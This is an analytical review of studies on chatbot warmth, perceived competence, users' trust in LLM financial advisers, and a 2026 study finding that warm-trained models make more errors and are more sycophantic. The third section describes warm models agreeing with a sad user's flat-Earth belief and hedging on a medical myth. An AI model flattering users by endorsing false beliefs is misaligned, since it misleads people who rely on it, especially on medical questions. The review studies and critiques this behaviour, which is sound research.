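Kadambi and colleagues tested more directly whether warmth and competence trade off by varying the two separately in an experiment with Gemini 2.0. The table shows the change in ratings, on seven-point scales, when one quality rose from its minimum to its maximum level, averaged over the levels of the other.

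| Quality raised | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 | +2.31 |

Warmth and competence each slightly improved ratings of the other, so making the bot warmer did not lower its perceived competence. Psychologists call this spread of a good impression from one quality to another a halo effect.

A bot with minimal warmth may seem cold, so comparing medium with maximal warmth is more useful for most designers. Moving from medium to maximal raised perceived warmth by 1.08 points but barely changed perceived competence (−0.04) or trust (+0.06). The extra friendliness caused no detectable loss in either, though the data are also compatible with a drop in perceived competence of about 0.3 points.

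Kadambi and colleagues also say that a very friendly but incompetent bot seemed less humanlike and more frustrating, but their statistical tests do not support this well. On average, warmth reduced frustration by 0.74 points, and its effect on how humanlike the bot seemed did not depend reliably on competence (p = .154).

These results are good evidence that a friendly agent can seem competent, but weaker evidence that a casual one can. The instructions did not mention contractions, slang or emojis, so Gemini could have followed them in fairly formal language. The participants, who averaged about 21 years old, also rated each version after only two exchanges, too few to discover many of a bot's mistakes.

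The instructions included confidence in their definition of competence, so a bot could have seemed more competent because it sounded confident, whether or not its answers were right.

### Whether people notice bad advice

People may find it especially hard to judge advice on subjects they know little about. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had people talk to AI financial advisers built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In one part of the study, 31 people each tried two advisers, one that was extroverted, agreeable and open but not very conscientious, and one with the opposite traits.

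Participants played an investor with particular preferences, told the adviser about them and discussed four stocks. They then ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared their rankings with an expert's. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. People scored 0.12 on average with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one, yet they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again:

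| Rating (out of 7) | Conscientious | Extroverted | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use the adviser | 4.89 | 5.46 | .005 |
| Emotional trust, all participants | 5.04 | 5.15 | .600 |
| Emotional trust, where both advisers had understood the investor's preferences | 4.71 | 5.24 | .034 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | 5.96 | 6.08 | .538 |

*The Decision to Verify* cites this study as showing that people trusted the extroverted adviser more despite its worse guidance. The ratings support this only for emotional trust, and only in a subgroup that, judging by the averages, had 17 people. People found the extroverted adviser more appealing but not noticeably more knowledgeable.

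It is also uncertain whether its guidance was worse. With only four stocks, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the score from 1 to 0.8, so scores vary a lot by chance. If everyone had ranked the stocks at random, the two averages would still differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

The other part of the study gives better evidence that people can't recognise good advice. In it, 29 people compared an adviser that used the investor's preferences with one that ignored them. When the first adviser had understood the preferences, people's rankings matched the expert's much better than with the second (0.48 compared with 0.11), but people trusted the two advisers' competence about equally (5.86 and 5.81). When the first adviser had misunderstood the preferences, the match fell to −0.23, so people tended to favour the wrong stocks.

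An agent can therefore seem credible without being reliable, and people may not notice when it becomes more reliable. A pleasant manner could be risky, because users who can't judge the advice may choose an adviser by its manner. But extroversion is a whole personality rather than a register. The instructions also made the extroverted adviser less conscientious, which might have worsened its advice even if it had used the same words.

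### Whether warmth makes the answers less accurate

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a friendly manner affects a model's reliability. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

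The original models were wrong on between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the model and subject. Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.) The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9. It also depended on what else the user's message contained:

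| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Another example, from the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026), is the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models identify it as a hoax, but a warm model's reply began by calling coughing "an interesting response".

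The researchers ruled out some other explanations. When they trained three of the models on direct, emotionally neutral versions of the same conversations, the error rate changed by between −13 and +3 points, so the training process itself did not cause the increase in errors. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

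Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. This matters because an instruction is the easiest way for a company to set a bot's tone. A friendlier tone that users choose in their settings might carry the same risk if the setting works by instructing the model, though the experiment did not test such settings.

Informal language was only part of the warm style. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the full instructions. The researchers told the model to use contractions and a "relaxed, conversational, and down-to-earth informal style", but no emojis. They also told it to reassure users, validate their feelings and write like their closest friend. When asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden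 meat, one warm model began "I'm so glad you reached out" and then said that many such foods sometimes do.

Validation seems a more likely cause of the errors than contractions. Training a model to comfort people may also make it less likely to contradict them, whereas "it's" and "it is" can introduce the same fact. But the experiment can't separate the effects of validation and contractions. The instructions for the neutral style removed empathy, encouragement and exclamation marks without asking for formal language, so the results don't show that formal wording protects accuracy. Researchers could test the effects separately by training one model on casual but unsympathetic replies and another on formal, sympathetic ones.

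The result also does not apply to every kind of bot. A scripted shop bot takes the delivery date from a database, so writing "Awesome" before the date does not affect its accuracy. The five language models date from 2024, and developers may since have found ways to make models both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement to the training data, such as replies from skilled therapists.

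If a warm manner makes a model less accurate and people more likely to accept its mistakes, the two effects multiply. Suppose a neutral agent gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and people accept 35% of those, or seven wrong answers. If a warm agent gets 27 wrong and people accept 53% of them, they accept about 14, roughly twice as many. This is only an illustration, because the increases come from experiments with different models and questions, and the evidence on acceptance is weak.

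In a direct test, people would question a warm model and a neutral model that were not required to give the same answers, and researchers would then count the false statements people believed. The test would also need a model that was casual but not sympathetic, since neither experiment shows the effect of informal wording alone.
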